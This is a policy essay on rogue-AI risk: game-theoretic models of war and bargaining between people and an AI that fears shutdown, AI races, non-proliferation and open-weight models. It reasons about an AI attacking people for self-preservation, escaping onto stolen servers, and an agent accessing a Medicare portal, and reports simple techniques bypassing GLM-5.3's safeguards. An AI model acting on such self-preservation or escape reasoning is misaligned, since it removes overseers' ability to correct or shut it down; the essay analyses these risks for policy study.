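In *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence*, Totschnig (2023) argues that earlier writers neglected the possibility that an AI would attack people because it saw them as a threat to its existence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes this situation as a security dilemma, in which people fear that AI will gain the upper hand and AI expects them to shut it down. Countries in this position often negotiate, and Goldstein (2025) asks in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* whether people and AI could do the same.

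He assumes that the AI has goals that conflict with people's, can reason about how people will respond, and is roughly as powerful as they are. It could be one system, a swarm of copies or many AIs with a government of their own. He also assumes that both sides mostly act rationally.

Goldstein's analysis starts from a standard model of war, set out by James Fearon in 1995, in which two sides compete for a pot of resources and fighting destroys some of it. If a war would destroy 20 percent and each side has a 50 percent chance of winning the rest, each can expect 40 percent from fighting. Both would do better with any split that gave each more than 40 percent. War therefore needs a further explanation, and Goldstein thinks the usual ones apply especially well to people and AI.

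The two sides may disagree about who would win. If fighting destroyed 20 percent of the pot and each side thought it had a 70 percent chance of winning, each would expect 56 percent of the original pot from fighting, and no split could give both of them that much. Goldstein expects many people to assume that AI will always be docile and to treat their own victory as certain. A deal would then be impossible if the AI put its chance above 25 percent. The AI's real chance would be hard to estimate, because test scores don't translate into odds of winning a war and no such war has ever happened.

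Goldstein recommends better ways of measuring what AI can do, more research into how it reasons, and war games. Generous and colleagues want more secrecy because developers now train AI on published methods for detecting malicious behaviour. They compare this to giving an enemy "our war plans". These aims conflict, since an AI that knows little about a defence may overestimate its chances of success. One compromise would be to publish how often a defence stops attacks in tests, but not how it stops them.

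A deal can also fail because one side is getting stronger. If the AI had a 30 percent chance of winning now, people could expect to get 56 percent of the pot by fighting. If its chance later rose to 80 percent, the AI could expect 64 percent and would refuse any split that left people with more than 36 percent. It could promise not to use its new strength, but people would have little reason to believe it, so they might attack first.

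These roles reverse while people are building a defence, because the AI is the side getting weaker. People could promise now to leave the AI alone, then delete it once the defence works. Goldstein sees a similar problem with off switches. An AI that accepts one becomes less powerful, and so less able to make people keep their side of the bargain.

To address such shifts, he proposes limiting how fast AI improves and stopping AI systems from improving one another. This could keep the balance steady, but competing companies would all have to accept the limits.

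Goldstein also worries that a war with AI would be hard to limit. Human enemies often stop at a river or spare each other's cities, because each has something similar to lose. An AI may have no cities or civilians, and its data centres may be inside human cities. He suggests giving AI its own territory, such as Antarctica, or publishing a list that matches each human city to a computing cluster people would destroy if the AI attacked that city. Neither idea suits a rogue AI scattered across thousands of hacked computers, and a territory would give it the safe base that defenders want to deny it.

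### Contracts for AI

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems some legal rights before they become dangerous. They treat people and AI as two players, each of which can attack the other or ignore it, with these illustrative payoffs:

| | People attack | People ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI ignores people** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

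The two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets a payoff of 1,000, when each could have had 3,000 if neither attacked. This assumes that a successful attack brings lasting control, that attacking is better than having to defend, and that fighting destroys resources, most of all when both sides attack.

Making attacks less rewarding for the AI may not stop it from attacking. Suppose a defence cut the AI's payoff from a surprise attack to 2,000 and changed nothing else. The AI would then prefer peace if it trusted people to leave it alone. But people would still gain by attacking, so the AI would expect an attack and strike anyway.

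A legal right not to be deleted would be fragile. If a surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have to give up at least 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile for the AI. That would leave them with less than the 3,000 they could get by ignoring it, so they would have no reason to keep the arrangement.

Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. If each side gained 3 from every trade, it would gain more from 1,667 trades than from a surprise attack. An attack would end the trading, so both sides would have a reason to keep the peace.

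They do not discount future gains, and say that doing so would generally just mean more trades. With their own numbers, this is too optimistic. If there were a 0.1 percent chance after each trade that the AI would be replaced, its expected gains from trading could never exceed 3,000, however long the arrangement lasted. The chance would have to be below 0.06 percent for trade to be worth more than 5,000. Larger trades would help. The right to sue over deletion would also help, if the AI believed courts would enforce it.

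Trust would still matter, because each side would want to attack if it expected the other to. If peaceful trade were worth 6,000, the AI should choose it only if it thought people were more likely than not to do the same. If trade were worth 10,000, a one-in-six chance would be enough. Salib and Goldstein therefore want to grant the rights early, while people could still force AI to work for them, because people would then be giving up enough to make the offer believable.

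Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI could use its earnings to become powerful enough to win. They would forbid AI systems to buy weapons or political influence, or to improve themselves without human oversight. They also would not give AI systems a right to copy themselves freely or to keep their activities private. Courts could fine an AI that broke these rules, but only if they could find its money.

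Trade also requires people to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that even an AI that was better than people at everything might pay them to maintain its servers, because its own time would be worth more elsewhere. They concede that this would stop working if, for example, AI needed the same scarce energy that keeps people alive.

Treating humanity as one player ignores the possibility that an AI might trust an American court and still expect the Chinese army, or its own developer's competitors, to attack it. There could also be many AIs, and one that was content to trade could not stop another from rebelling.

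The proposal suits AI systems that have not yet escaped better than those that have. Offering a bank account to an AI hiding on stolen servers would encourage others to escape. For an AI still under its developer's control, the prospect of trade could make a new defence less provocative. The AI that valued leaving people in charge at 5 would attack before the defence was ready, but it would have no reason to attack if trade raised that value above 10.

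## Would building AI defenders speed up the AI race?

The most ambitious AI defenders would probably speed up the race to build powerful AI. Developers would need frontier models to build them, rivals would have reason to fear them, and people who feel protected from accidents may take more risks. Hardening speeds up the race much less, and could even slow it by making losing less frightening.

### Keeping up with the attacker

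Bengio's Plan B calls for a defender at least as capable as the AI it has to fight. Anyone who accepts this has a reason to build frontier models, because a defender based on last year's model might lose to a rogue based on this year's. Rivals can then make the same argument about the new model. Five companies could all eventually match the best possible attacker, but if each wants to stay ahead of the other four, only one can succeed at a time, and the rest always have a reason to speed up.

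Developers may also need frontier models to make a defender trustworthy. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) take this argument for racing seriously, though they oppose a race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that at least matches the most competent people at every kind of mental work. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as their developers intend, may need to study powerful systems because findings about weaker ones may not carry over. Powerful systems might also do some of the research. In that case, slowing AI down would slow alignment research too.

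OpenAI once had a plan of this kind. In 2023, it set out to build an automated researcher that would help align more powerful systems, and it promised the project a fifth of the computing power it had secured. It disbanded the team the following year but stayed in the race to build more powerful models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a report that the company also broke its promise about the computing power.

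Hunting a rogue AI may require a frontier model, but most hardening against attacks doesn't. AI companies have an incentive to downplay this difference, much as Soviet weapons designers used Reagan's missile defense program to win funding for projects they already wanted.

### Anthropic and its critics

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a version of the protective argument. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls AI systems "among our best tools" for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. But he relies more on a "race to the top", in which a successful company adopts safer practices and its competitors copy them to attract staff and customers. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in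 the practice.

Amodei denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, but he admits that the strategy works best for the leading company and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because AI has great benefits and authoritarian states must not build it first. But in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower improvement in AI capabilities so that work on the risks could keep up. In November, he proposed laws that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

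In *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which the Center for AI Safety organised, a coalition of scientists, lawyers and technologists said on November 18 that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". They also accused the company of weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for regulation that serves its own interests. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports more detailed charges from the center, including that Anthropic presents self-improvement to investors as a core advantage and that in February it dropped its commitments to pause on its own if its models became too dangerous.

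Anthropic's shares began trading the next day. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the company raised more than $81 billion and that the statement had over 1,000 signatories within a week. The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the physicist Max Tegmark and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible, so they can't all be objecting to Anthropic's speed. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the center, said they shared a fear of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good".

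The policy advocate Nathan Calvin had made a more specific case in October. His list, reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), includes $500 billion of deals for computing power, the fact that Claude now "leads" 26 percent of AI development tasks, and a comment from the company that "you can't do safety from second place". If every laboratory believed that, none would risk slowing down. Amodei contradicts this comment in his own essay, where he writes that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead.

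Amodei replied to Calvin that the computing deals were ordinary business and that Anthropic could have handled the comment better. He said the changes to its safety policy were necessary for flexibility. He also listed safety decisions that had cost the company money, such as delaying the release of Claude Mythos, supporting a California AI safety law and refusing to sell to companies based in China. He thinks these far outweigh Calvin's list.

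Both lists are accurate, but neither shows whether Anthropic has made AI safer overall. If Anthropic's example cut every company's chance of causing a catastrophe by 10 percent, and the faster pace then raised that chance by 20 percent, the total risk would be 8 percent higher than without Anthropic. Nobody has measured either effect. Amodei's argument is strongest if other companies would have moved almost as fast without Anthropic.

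Competition can also weaken a company's safety commitments. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which looser safety commitments speed up development, and faster development encourages companies to loosen them further. A company that paused alone might only fall behind, so each step in the cycle can look reasonable to the company taking it. PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports a less generous explanation from experts, who told the Associated Press that the two companies seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules.

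The protective argument also depends on the company being able to control what it builds. In September, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one (Fortune, 2026). He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. Anthropic responded to criticism that month by pointing to "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Both could be right, because safeguards that work on today's models may fail on a superintelligent one.

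### Pivotal acts

Some people have hoped that the first laboratory to control a very powerful AI would use it to make the world safe through a "pivotal act", a single large act that changes humanity's course. The usual example is preventing anyone else from building a dangerous AI, by force if necessary. A hunter AI that could delete a rogue AI from any data centre could probably also delete a competitor's unfinished model.

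The AI researcher Andrew Critch objects that even intending a pivotal act does harm. A laboratory that expects a competitor to shut it down has little reason to share its safety research and a strong reason to finish first. If it had planned a year of tests but expected the competitor to be ready in six months, it might skip half of them. It might also ask its government to seize the competitor. Secrecy would help only until someone leaked the plan, and employees who thought the plan was wrong would have a reason to leak it.

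In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch recommends reaching the same goal through many smaller acts by different people and institutions. For example, chip makers could track their products, governments could inspect data centres and laboratories could agree on limits. He accepts that this takes more coordination, but he thinks it may be more feasible and involve less extreme risks.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued in 2022 that a pivotal act was necessary because, even if one careful laboratory built a superintelligence it could control, a less careful laboratory might soon build one it couldn't. Sharing safety methods wouldn't help if the second laboratory ignored them. His example of an act powerful enough to prevent this was destroying the world's advanced AI chips, though he meant it as an illustration, not a plan.

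Yudkowsky is right that 19 cooperative laboratories can't protect the world from a twentieth that refuses to cooperate, which is a weakness in Critch's approach. But even if a pivotal act were necessary, the other laboratories would have a reason to hurry once they expected one. The act would also require an AI that is extremely powerful and reliably under control, and Yudkowsky himself thinks nobody knows how to build one. He has since called for governments to stop frontier development by international agreement. Such an agreement would still rely on force against anyone who refused, but governments would agree on the rules beforehand, so a laboratory would have less reason to fear a surprise attack from a competitor.

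### When protection invites risk

Risk compensation is the tendency to take more risks when something makes them less dangerous. Suppose an AI accident would do 100 units of harm and developers accept a 5 percent chance of one, for an expected harm of 5. A new defence reduces the harm from an accident to 40. If developers change nothing, the expected harm falls to 2. If they feel safe enough to skip tests and accept a 15 percent chance, the expected harm rises to 6. In this example, the defence increases expected harm if developers accept a chance above 12.5 percent.

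People don't always compensate this much. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had responded to safer cars by driving more dangerously, but later studies mostly found that seat belts saved lives overall. A developer can compensate only if fear of an accident was holding it back. A reckless company already moving as fast as it could would not speed up because of a new defence, but a cautious one might.

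Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found this pattern in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, using a mathematical model of two countries racing to deploy a dangerous technology. In each period, a country can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Deploying the powerful version improves a country's odds of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt both countries. Countries also learn over time, and one that has fully mastered the technology can deploy it without risk.

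Stafford and colleagues rate how bad each outcome is for a country, with winning at 0 and a disaster at 100 for every country. They assume that a disaster is always worse than losing, so losing falls somewhere between the two. They call the rating for losing "enmity", because losing to a bitter enemy is worse than losing to a friend.

In one of their examples, one country starts ahead and the weaker version has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster each time the leader deploys it. Solving the model with their settings gives these overall chances that the race ends in disaster:

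| Chance of disaster each time a country deploys its most powerful version | Overall chance if losing costs 30 | Overall chance if losing costs 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | 4% | 24% |
| 16% | 17% | 17% |
| 6% | 6% | 6% |

When the harm from losing is set at 30 and the most powerful version has a 22 percent chance of causing disaster, both countries hold it back and deploy the weaker version only if the country that is behind catches up. If safety research lowers the 22 percent to 16 percent, both countries deploy their most powerful versions immediately, and the overall chance of disaster rises from 4 percent to 17 percent. Even lowering the risk to 6 percent leaves the world slightly less safe than it was at 22 percent. But when the harm from losing is set at 60, the countries are willing to use their most powerful versions at all three levels of risk, so every safety improvement lowers the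 overall chance of disaster.

An AI defender would reduce the damage from a disaster but not its probability. Suppose it halved the harm from a disaster from 100 to 50 and left the harm from losing the race at 30. Losing would then be 60 percent as bad as a disaster, so the countries would behave as they do in the right-hand column. If the powerful version had a 22 percent chance of disaster, the overall chance would rise from 4 percent to 24 percent, and the expected harm from disasters would roughly triple, from about 4 to about 12. If the powerful version had only a 6 percent chance of disaster, the countries would already be using it without the defender, so adding the defender would halve the expected harm.

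These numbers illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. The model assumes that each country knows how advanced the other is, which real governments often don't. Its results are also for the safest pattern of behaviour that two self-interested countries could settle into, and real countries might act less safely. But the main results held after several changes to the model, such as adding more countries, making disasters hurt mainly the country that caused them, and removing the assumption that a country can eventually master the technology completely.

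The model also applies when an ambitious defensive project puts one country ahead. *Safety Not Guaranteed* compares the AI race to a footrace, in which a runner far behind gives up, but one slightly behind might win by cutting a corner. A country slightly behind may deploy a technology it barely understands if it strongly fears losing. The leader may then deploy its own version early to end the race before its rival causes a disaster. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, found that a leader can sometimes avoid this by sharing other discoveries with a rival that agrees not to pursue the dangerous technology.

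### Sabotage and repeated play

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND paper, models the race as a series of games between the United States and China. In the simplest game, economic growth is highest when both countries cooperate. But the game is a prisoner's dilemma, like Salib and Goldstein's game between people and AI, so both countries choose sabotage.

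Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the same structure to describe how supporters of an AGI race see it, with racing in place of sabotage. One country's payoffs are:

| | Other country holds back | Other country races |
|---|---|---|
| **Holds back** | 3 | 0 |
| **Races** | 4 | 2 |

Only the order of the numbers matters to the argument. Racing gives a country 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the other races. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back.

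Root then extended the basic game to include "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might bring, the option to strike first, and repeated play between the countries. Each addition strengthened the incentive to compete and made the situation less stable.

Repetition often helps rivals cooperate, so the result for repeated play may seem surprising. With the payoffs in the table, both countries could hold back if each threatened to race forever once the other had raced, as long as the chance of another round was at least 50 percent. But the threat works only if the betrayed country can still carry it out, and it might never be able to if winning one round of an AGI race gave the other country a decisive advantage.

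Root's last model offers more hope. It adds dangers that build up and threaten both countries, such as misuse, the spread of the technology and AI systems that don't do what their developers intend. These could make cooperation possible, including on non-proliferation.

The payoffs in the table show why, and how an AI defender could undo the benefit. Suppose each country that races causes accidents that lower both countries' expected payoffs by 1.5. A country that races while the other holds back then gets 2.5, less than the 3 it would get by holding back too. Two countries that trust each other can therefore both hold back. If they don't trust each other, they will still race, because a country whose rival races gets −1 by racing and −1.5 by holding back.

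Now suppose AI defenders reduce the harm from those accidents from 1.5 to 0.5. Racing against a country that holds back becomes worth 3.5, so both countries race again. Each ends up with 1 instead of the 3 it could have had without the defenders. The defenders removed much of the fear of accidents that had been helping the two countries cooperate.

The models assume that countries can do what the games allow, but *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that the threat to stop a rival's AI project by sabotage isn't credible. If that is right, mutual sabotage is less likely than Root's first game suggests, but the incentive to race would remain.

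Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the idea that racing is always the best choice. They argue that its supporters underestimate the risk of catastrophe and may overestimate the chance that AGI would let the winner dominate everyone else. They accept that racing might make sense for a country certain that its rival would race, but they think such certainty is implausible. A country's choices also influence its rival's, so a government that starts a crash programme to build the most capable defender may cause the race it was preparing for.

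### When defence slows the race

Defence can also make winning the race less valuable. If a country's power grid, banks and military networks could withstand a more advanced attacker, coming second would be less frightening. Suppose such defences reduced the payoff in the table for racing alone from 4 to 2.5 and raised the payoff for holding back alone from 0 to 2.5. Each country would then do better by holding back, whatever the other did.

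The model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* gives a similar result. If hardening cut the harm from losing from 60 to 30 and the powerful version had a 22 percent chance of disaster, the overall chance of disaster would fall from 24 percent to 4 percent. A defence that halved the harm from both losing and disaster would leave the countries' behaviour unchanged, so the total harm would also halve. In this model, a defence therefore encourages recklessness if it protects countries more from accidents than from each other.

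Many kinds of hardening protect against both rogue AI and rival countries. A hospital with secure software, for example, is safer from a runaway AI and from a foreign intelligence agency. A defensive AI that hunts down escaped AI systems mostly makes accidents less harmful, but if it can also attack a rival's computers, it makes losing the race more frightening. In this model, countries take more risk when accidents are less harmful and when losing is more frightening.

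Frelinger and Mueller's resilience strategy rests on a similar idea and does not require the United States to win the race or limit its pace. A government confident in such defences could respond to news of a rival's breakthrough by checking its networks instead of ordering its own laboratories to hurry.

Defensive work can also use up resources that would otherwise go into more powerful AI or new weapons. If an intelligence agency with a fixed budget assigns 100 programmers to repair flaws, it has 100 fewer to exploit them. Project Glasswing cost Anthropic revenue, but delaying the general release of Mythos did not by itself slow research, because the model already existed. The trade-off is also weak for companies that can raise tens of billions of dollars, which can pay for both defence and faster development. If defensive tools sell well, they may help fund the next frontier model.

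Defences will reduce the pressure to race only if leaders believe they will work. In Two Moonshots, an exercise that Smith and colleagues at RAND ran six times, players advised an American president after China began a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year. Those who thought AGI would give the first country to build it a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive responses. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead in return for an understanding with China. A hardened power grid might persuade some of the first group to wait, but probably not those who expect AGI to break through any defence.

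## Would limiting who has dangerous AI work better?

Any company that can build a dangerous AI system might lose control of it, so one alternative to AI defenders is to limit how many companies can build one. If this worked, it would reduce the danger without anyone having to release an AI to hunt rogue ones. But the controls that governments and companies tried in 2026 delayed the spread of dangerous AI by months at best. The best-documented escapes that year also began at Anthropic and OpenAI, and almost any plan would let those two companies keep building models.

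### Chips, weights and access

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) relies on MAIM, the threat of sabotage, to restrain superpowers. It proposes non-proliferation to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and small pariah states, because they are less predictable.

One proposal would have governments control advanced AI chips the way they control enriched uranium. A company selling the chips would need a licence naming the buyer, and the buyer would have to report every resale or move. Inspectors would visit data centres to count the chips, and tamper-evident cameras would monitor them between visits. Without such checks, a firm in Singapore could buy chips legally and secretly send them on to China.

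Software built into the chips could enforce some of these rules. A chip could estimate its location by exchanging signals with computers at known locations. If a reply arrives within two milliseconds, the computer that sent it can't be more than 300 kilometres away, because nothing travels faster than light. A chip in the wrong country could then shut down. Chips could also stop working unless their supplier regularly renewed a digital permit, much as an owner can lock a stolen iPhone.

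Model weights need protection because anyone who has them can run the model, copy it and remove its safeguards. Hendrycks and his co-authors want companies to vet their staff and limit access to those who need the weights, in order to stop well-funded terrorists and employees who might leak a model on principle. Keeping out a superpower's spies could take years, and American companies would have to remove many of their Chinese researchers, which Hendrycks and his co-authors consider self-defeating.

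People can also misuse a model without having its weights, by asking it for help. Companies can train models to refuse, filter questions and answers, and check who their customers are. A virologist could prove her identity and get help that an anonymous user could not. The paper proposes making developers partly liable for catastrophic misuse instead of requiring a licence for each model, because good safeguards change too quickly for most agencies to keep up.

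These measures mostly address people who misuse AI. They could also help against an AI that nobody controls, since fewer careless organisations could build one and it would be harder for a model to copy its own weights to an outside server. But they offer little protection when a legitimate owner loses control of its AI. For example, the OpenAI agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal belonged to a company that was fully entitled to its chips and its model.

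### Uranium, nerve gas and software

Nuclear non-proliferation has worked better than many people expected. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Countries that supply nuclear materials coordinate their export controls, and enemies have sometimes helped one another. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid to secure uranium and chemical weapons in Russia. Hendrycks and colleagues think China and the United States share a similar interest in keeping AI chips away from terrorists.

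Chemical weapons are a less encouraging precedent, because many of the ingredients have ordinary uses. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo bought what it needed through front companies and released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

Advanced AI chips, like enriched uranium, are scarce and hard to make. But nuclear programmes have a fairly sharp line between peaceful and military use, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists points out, and AI has none. A data centre used to answer customers' questions could be switched to planning cyberattacks the same day.

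Any given level of AI ability also gets rapidly cheaper to reproduce, even though the best model costs more every year, as the policy researcher Helen Toner observes in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. If a model that can help an amateur make a deadly virus cost $300 million to train today, and the cost fell by two-thirds each year, training an equally capable model would cost about $1.2 million after five years. Toner compares this to a world in which a bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the abilities of frontier models within a year or less.

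Finally, unlike uranium, a model's weights can be copied and kept in many places at once. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, calls the risk of misuse from releasing a dangerous model's weights persistent and irreversible. After release, the developer can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model.

Toner's argument is compatible with some controls. Restricting chips won't stop someone from putting eight of them in a basement, but it could reduce the number of companies able to assemble the hundreds of thousands that a frontier model may need. This difference matters for rogue AI because defenders can study and prepare for a model that is already widespread, whereas a rogue AI more capable than anything they have seen would probably come from one of the few laboratories at the frontier.

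### How long a lead lasts

On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts it 93 days behind closed models, counting back to the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a combined index of tests. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

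The lead seems longer in hacking. In October, Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. In July, AISI used different tests and slightly older models and found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

The estimated gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of roughly four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the longer estimate may be more accurate. All these figures are less than a year, which is very little time to replace the software in a country's hospitals.

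They also leave out models that companies keep private. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier without releasing the models. The real lead over the public could therefore be longer, but a dangerous model could also spend longer inside a company, where few outsiders would notice a problem.

Chip controls have limited Chinese companies less than one might expect. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that 72 percent of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. Yet a Chinese model is only three months behind on Raschka's measure. The shortage is more obvious when a company has to serve its customers. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July because it lacked computing power. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko,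 2026) explains that publishing the weights would let other organisations run the model on their own machines. Chip controls may therefore have given Chinese developers another reason to give their models away, although non-proliferation is meant to stop models from spreading.

### What governments tried in 2026

On June 12, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Both returned on July 1.

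Within days of the order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download. Cyber Security News' *China’s New Zhipu AI Reportedly Matches Claude Mythos in Vulnerability Detection* reported that it was as good as Mythos at some tasks, but CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, put its hacking ability at about the level of a Claude model from February. The order may have denied attackers a few months of extra capability, but it also took the models away from anyone using them for defence. Nineteen days is too short to judge a policy, but the government could switch off an American company's models almost at once and could do nothing about a Chinese model that people had already downloaded.

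Later that month, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, urged organisations to prepare for AI-driven attacks. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) took this to mean that the agencies no longer believed they could keep such capabilities from malicious actors.

Companies can also lose a lead through their own products. In distillation, a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers, which it may be able to collect as an ordinary customer. In September, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, of doing this on an "industrial scale" (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026).

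It is unclear how much distillation explains. A White House memo in April said that models built this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer consistently true, citing the hacking ability of an earlier Z.ai model. Anthropic later strengthened its defences against distillation, but this did not stop Moonshot from narrowing the gap in October with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, treats this as a counterexample to the claim that Chinese models depend entirely on distillation. One model can't settle this, because Moonshot might have used answers it already had or found a way around the new defences.

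### After the capability spread

GLM-5.3 is the best test so far of what happens when a dangerous capability becomes widely available. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai had trained the model to find security flaws and thought it risky enough to delay releasing the weights for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) then found that simple techniques got past those safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. Anthropic, which published the tests, competes with Z.ai, but the result is plausible because anyone with the weights can alter the model.

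By the time the weights came out in late August, Project Glasswing's defenders had had nearly five months with Mythos Preview, so non-proliferation had worked as a delay. But Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, showed how a delay can be wasted. They gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for Firefox that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. The model built working attacks on six versions of the browser for about $1,000 each. An attacker could have read the files on a user's computer if the user merely visited a malicious page.

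The spread of GLM-5.3 had not caused a collapse by the end of October. Nathan Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, had argued a few weeks earlier that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April. After the wave of serious flaws that month, he largely stood by this but admitted he was nervous and thought "fine" might understate the turbulence ahead.

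His evidence is weaker than it looks because GLM-5.3 reached attackers after defenders had spent months repairing the most important software. Its limited effects don't show what would have happened if attackers had had a model like it in April, and they may even show that the delay was useful. They do count against the most alarming predictions about open-weight models, although attackers had been using this one for only about two months.

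### Adapting instead

Toner calls the period between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During this time, governments know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. She suggests helping power companies and other essential services improve their security, planning how to recover from large attacks, screening DNA orders, and stockpiling masks. Much of this doesn't require AI. Governments could also lengthen the buffer by delaying the release of new capabilities and getting better at predicting them.

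Toner criticises Hendrycks and his co-authors for wanting to prevent the spread of dangerous AI indefinitely, which she thinks would require more and more surveillance as models got cheaper. But *Superintelligence Strategy* says that non-proliferation is "not a permanent solution" and that it gives policymakers time to make society more resilient. The two sides are therefore closer than her title suggests, and they disagree mainly about how to divide effort between controls and preparation.

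The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will change society gradually, are more sceptical of controls. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, they return to that essay's argument about risk and call non-proliferation brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. One discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat it, and the damage would be worse if governments had neglected other defences.

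They point to the history of computer security. After worms began spreading across the early internet, companies paid people to report flaws, tested software automatically and distributed repairs faster. Nobody defended against worms by restricting access to computers. Tools that can find flaws on a scale no person could match have been free for years, and they came to be used mainly for defense because programmers could run them on their own code.

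This comparison is encouraging for large software companies but less so for everyone else. Open-source maintainers, for example, couldn't keep up with the flaws that Anthropic reported to them. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk without new investment. They also explain convincingly why governments neglect resilience. It needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, while a president can restrict a few AI companies with an order.

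But resilience may not protect people from the most dangerous kinds of rogue AI. Toner says her argument does not apply to AI takeover, because people have long experience adapting to dangerous tools but no experience adapting to machines more capable than themselves. Kapoor and Narayanan's essay is also about misuse. An adaptation buffer helps when people who use a capability safely have it before dangerous people do. If a laboratory loses control of its newest model, a new capability may be dangerous from the first day.

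### Who gets to keep it

Limiting who has dangerous AI gives more power to those who keep it. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare four futures for MIRI, the nonprofit that also criticised MAIM, and rate how much of each danger they involve:

| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries agree to halt dangerous AI | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
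| The United States races to control AI alone | High | Low | High | High |
| Companies compete with little regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries threaten to sabotage one another | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are judgements, and MIRI has long favoured a halt. But the second row shows a real weakness in the most extreme form of non-proliferation, an American monopoly. It could keep AI away from terrorists and still cause a war, because China would have good reason to fear it. The monopolist could also lose control of its own AI while hurrying to stay ahead.

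Hendrycks and his co-authors reply that non-proliferation does not require a monopoly. They want several responsible states to have powerful AI and explicitly reject a single American project. Within a country, they prefer mandatory tests and liability over nationalisation. This answers part of the objection, but someone still has to decide which states are responsible, and a country left off the list is unlikely to accept the decision as neutral.

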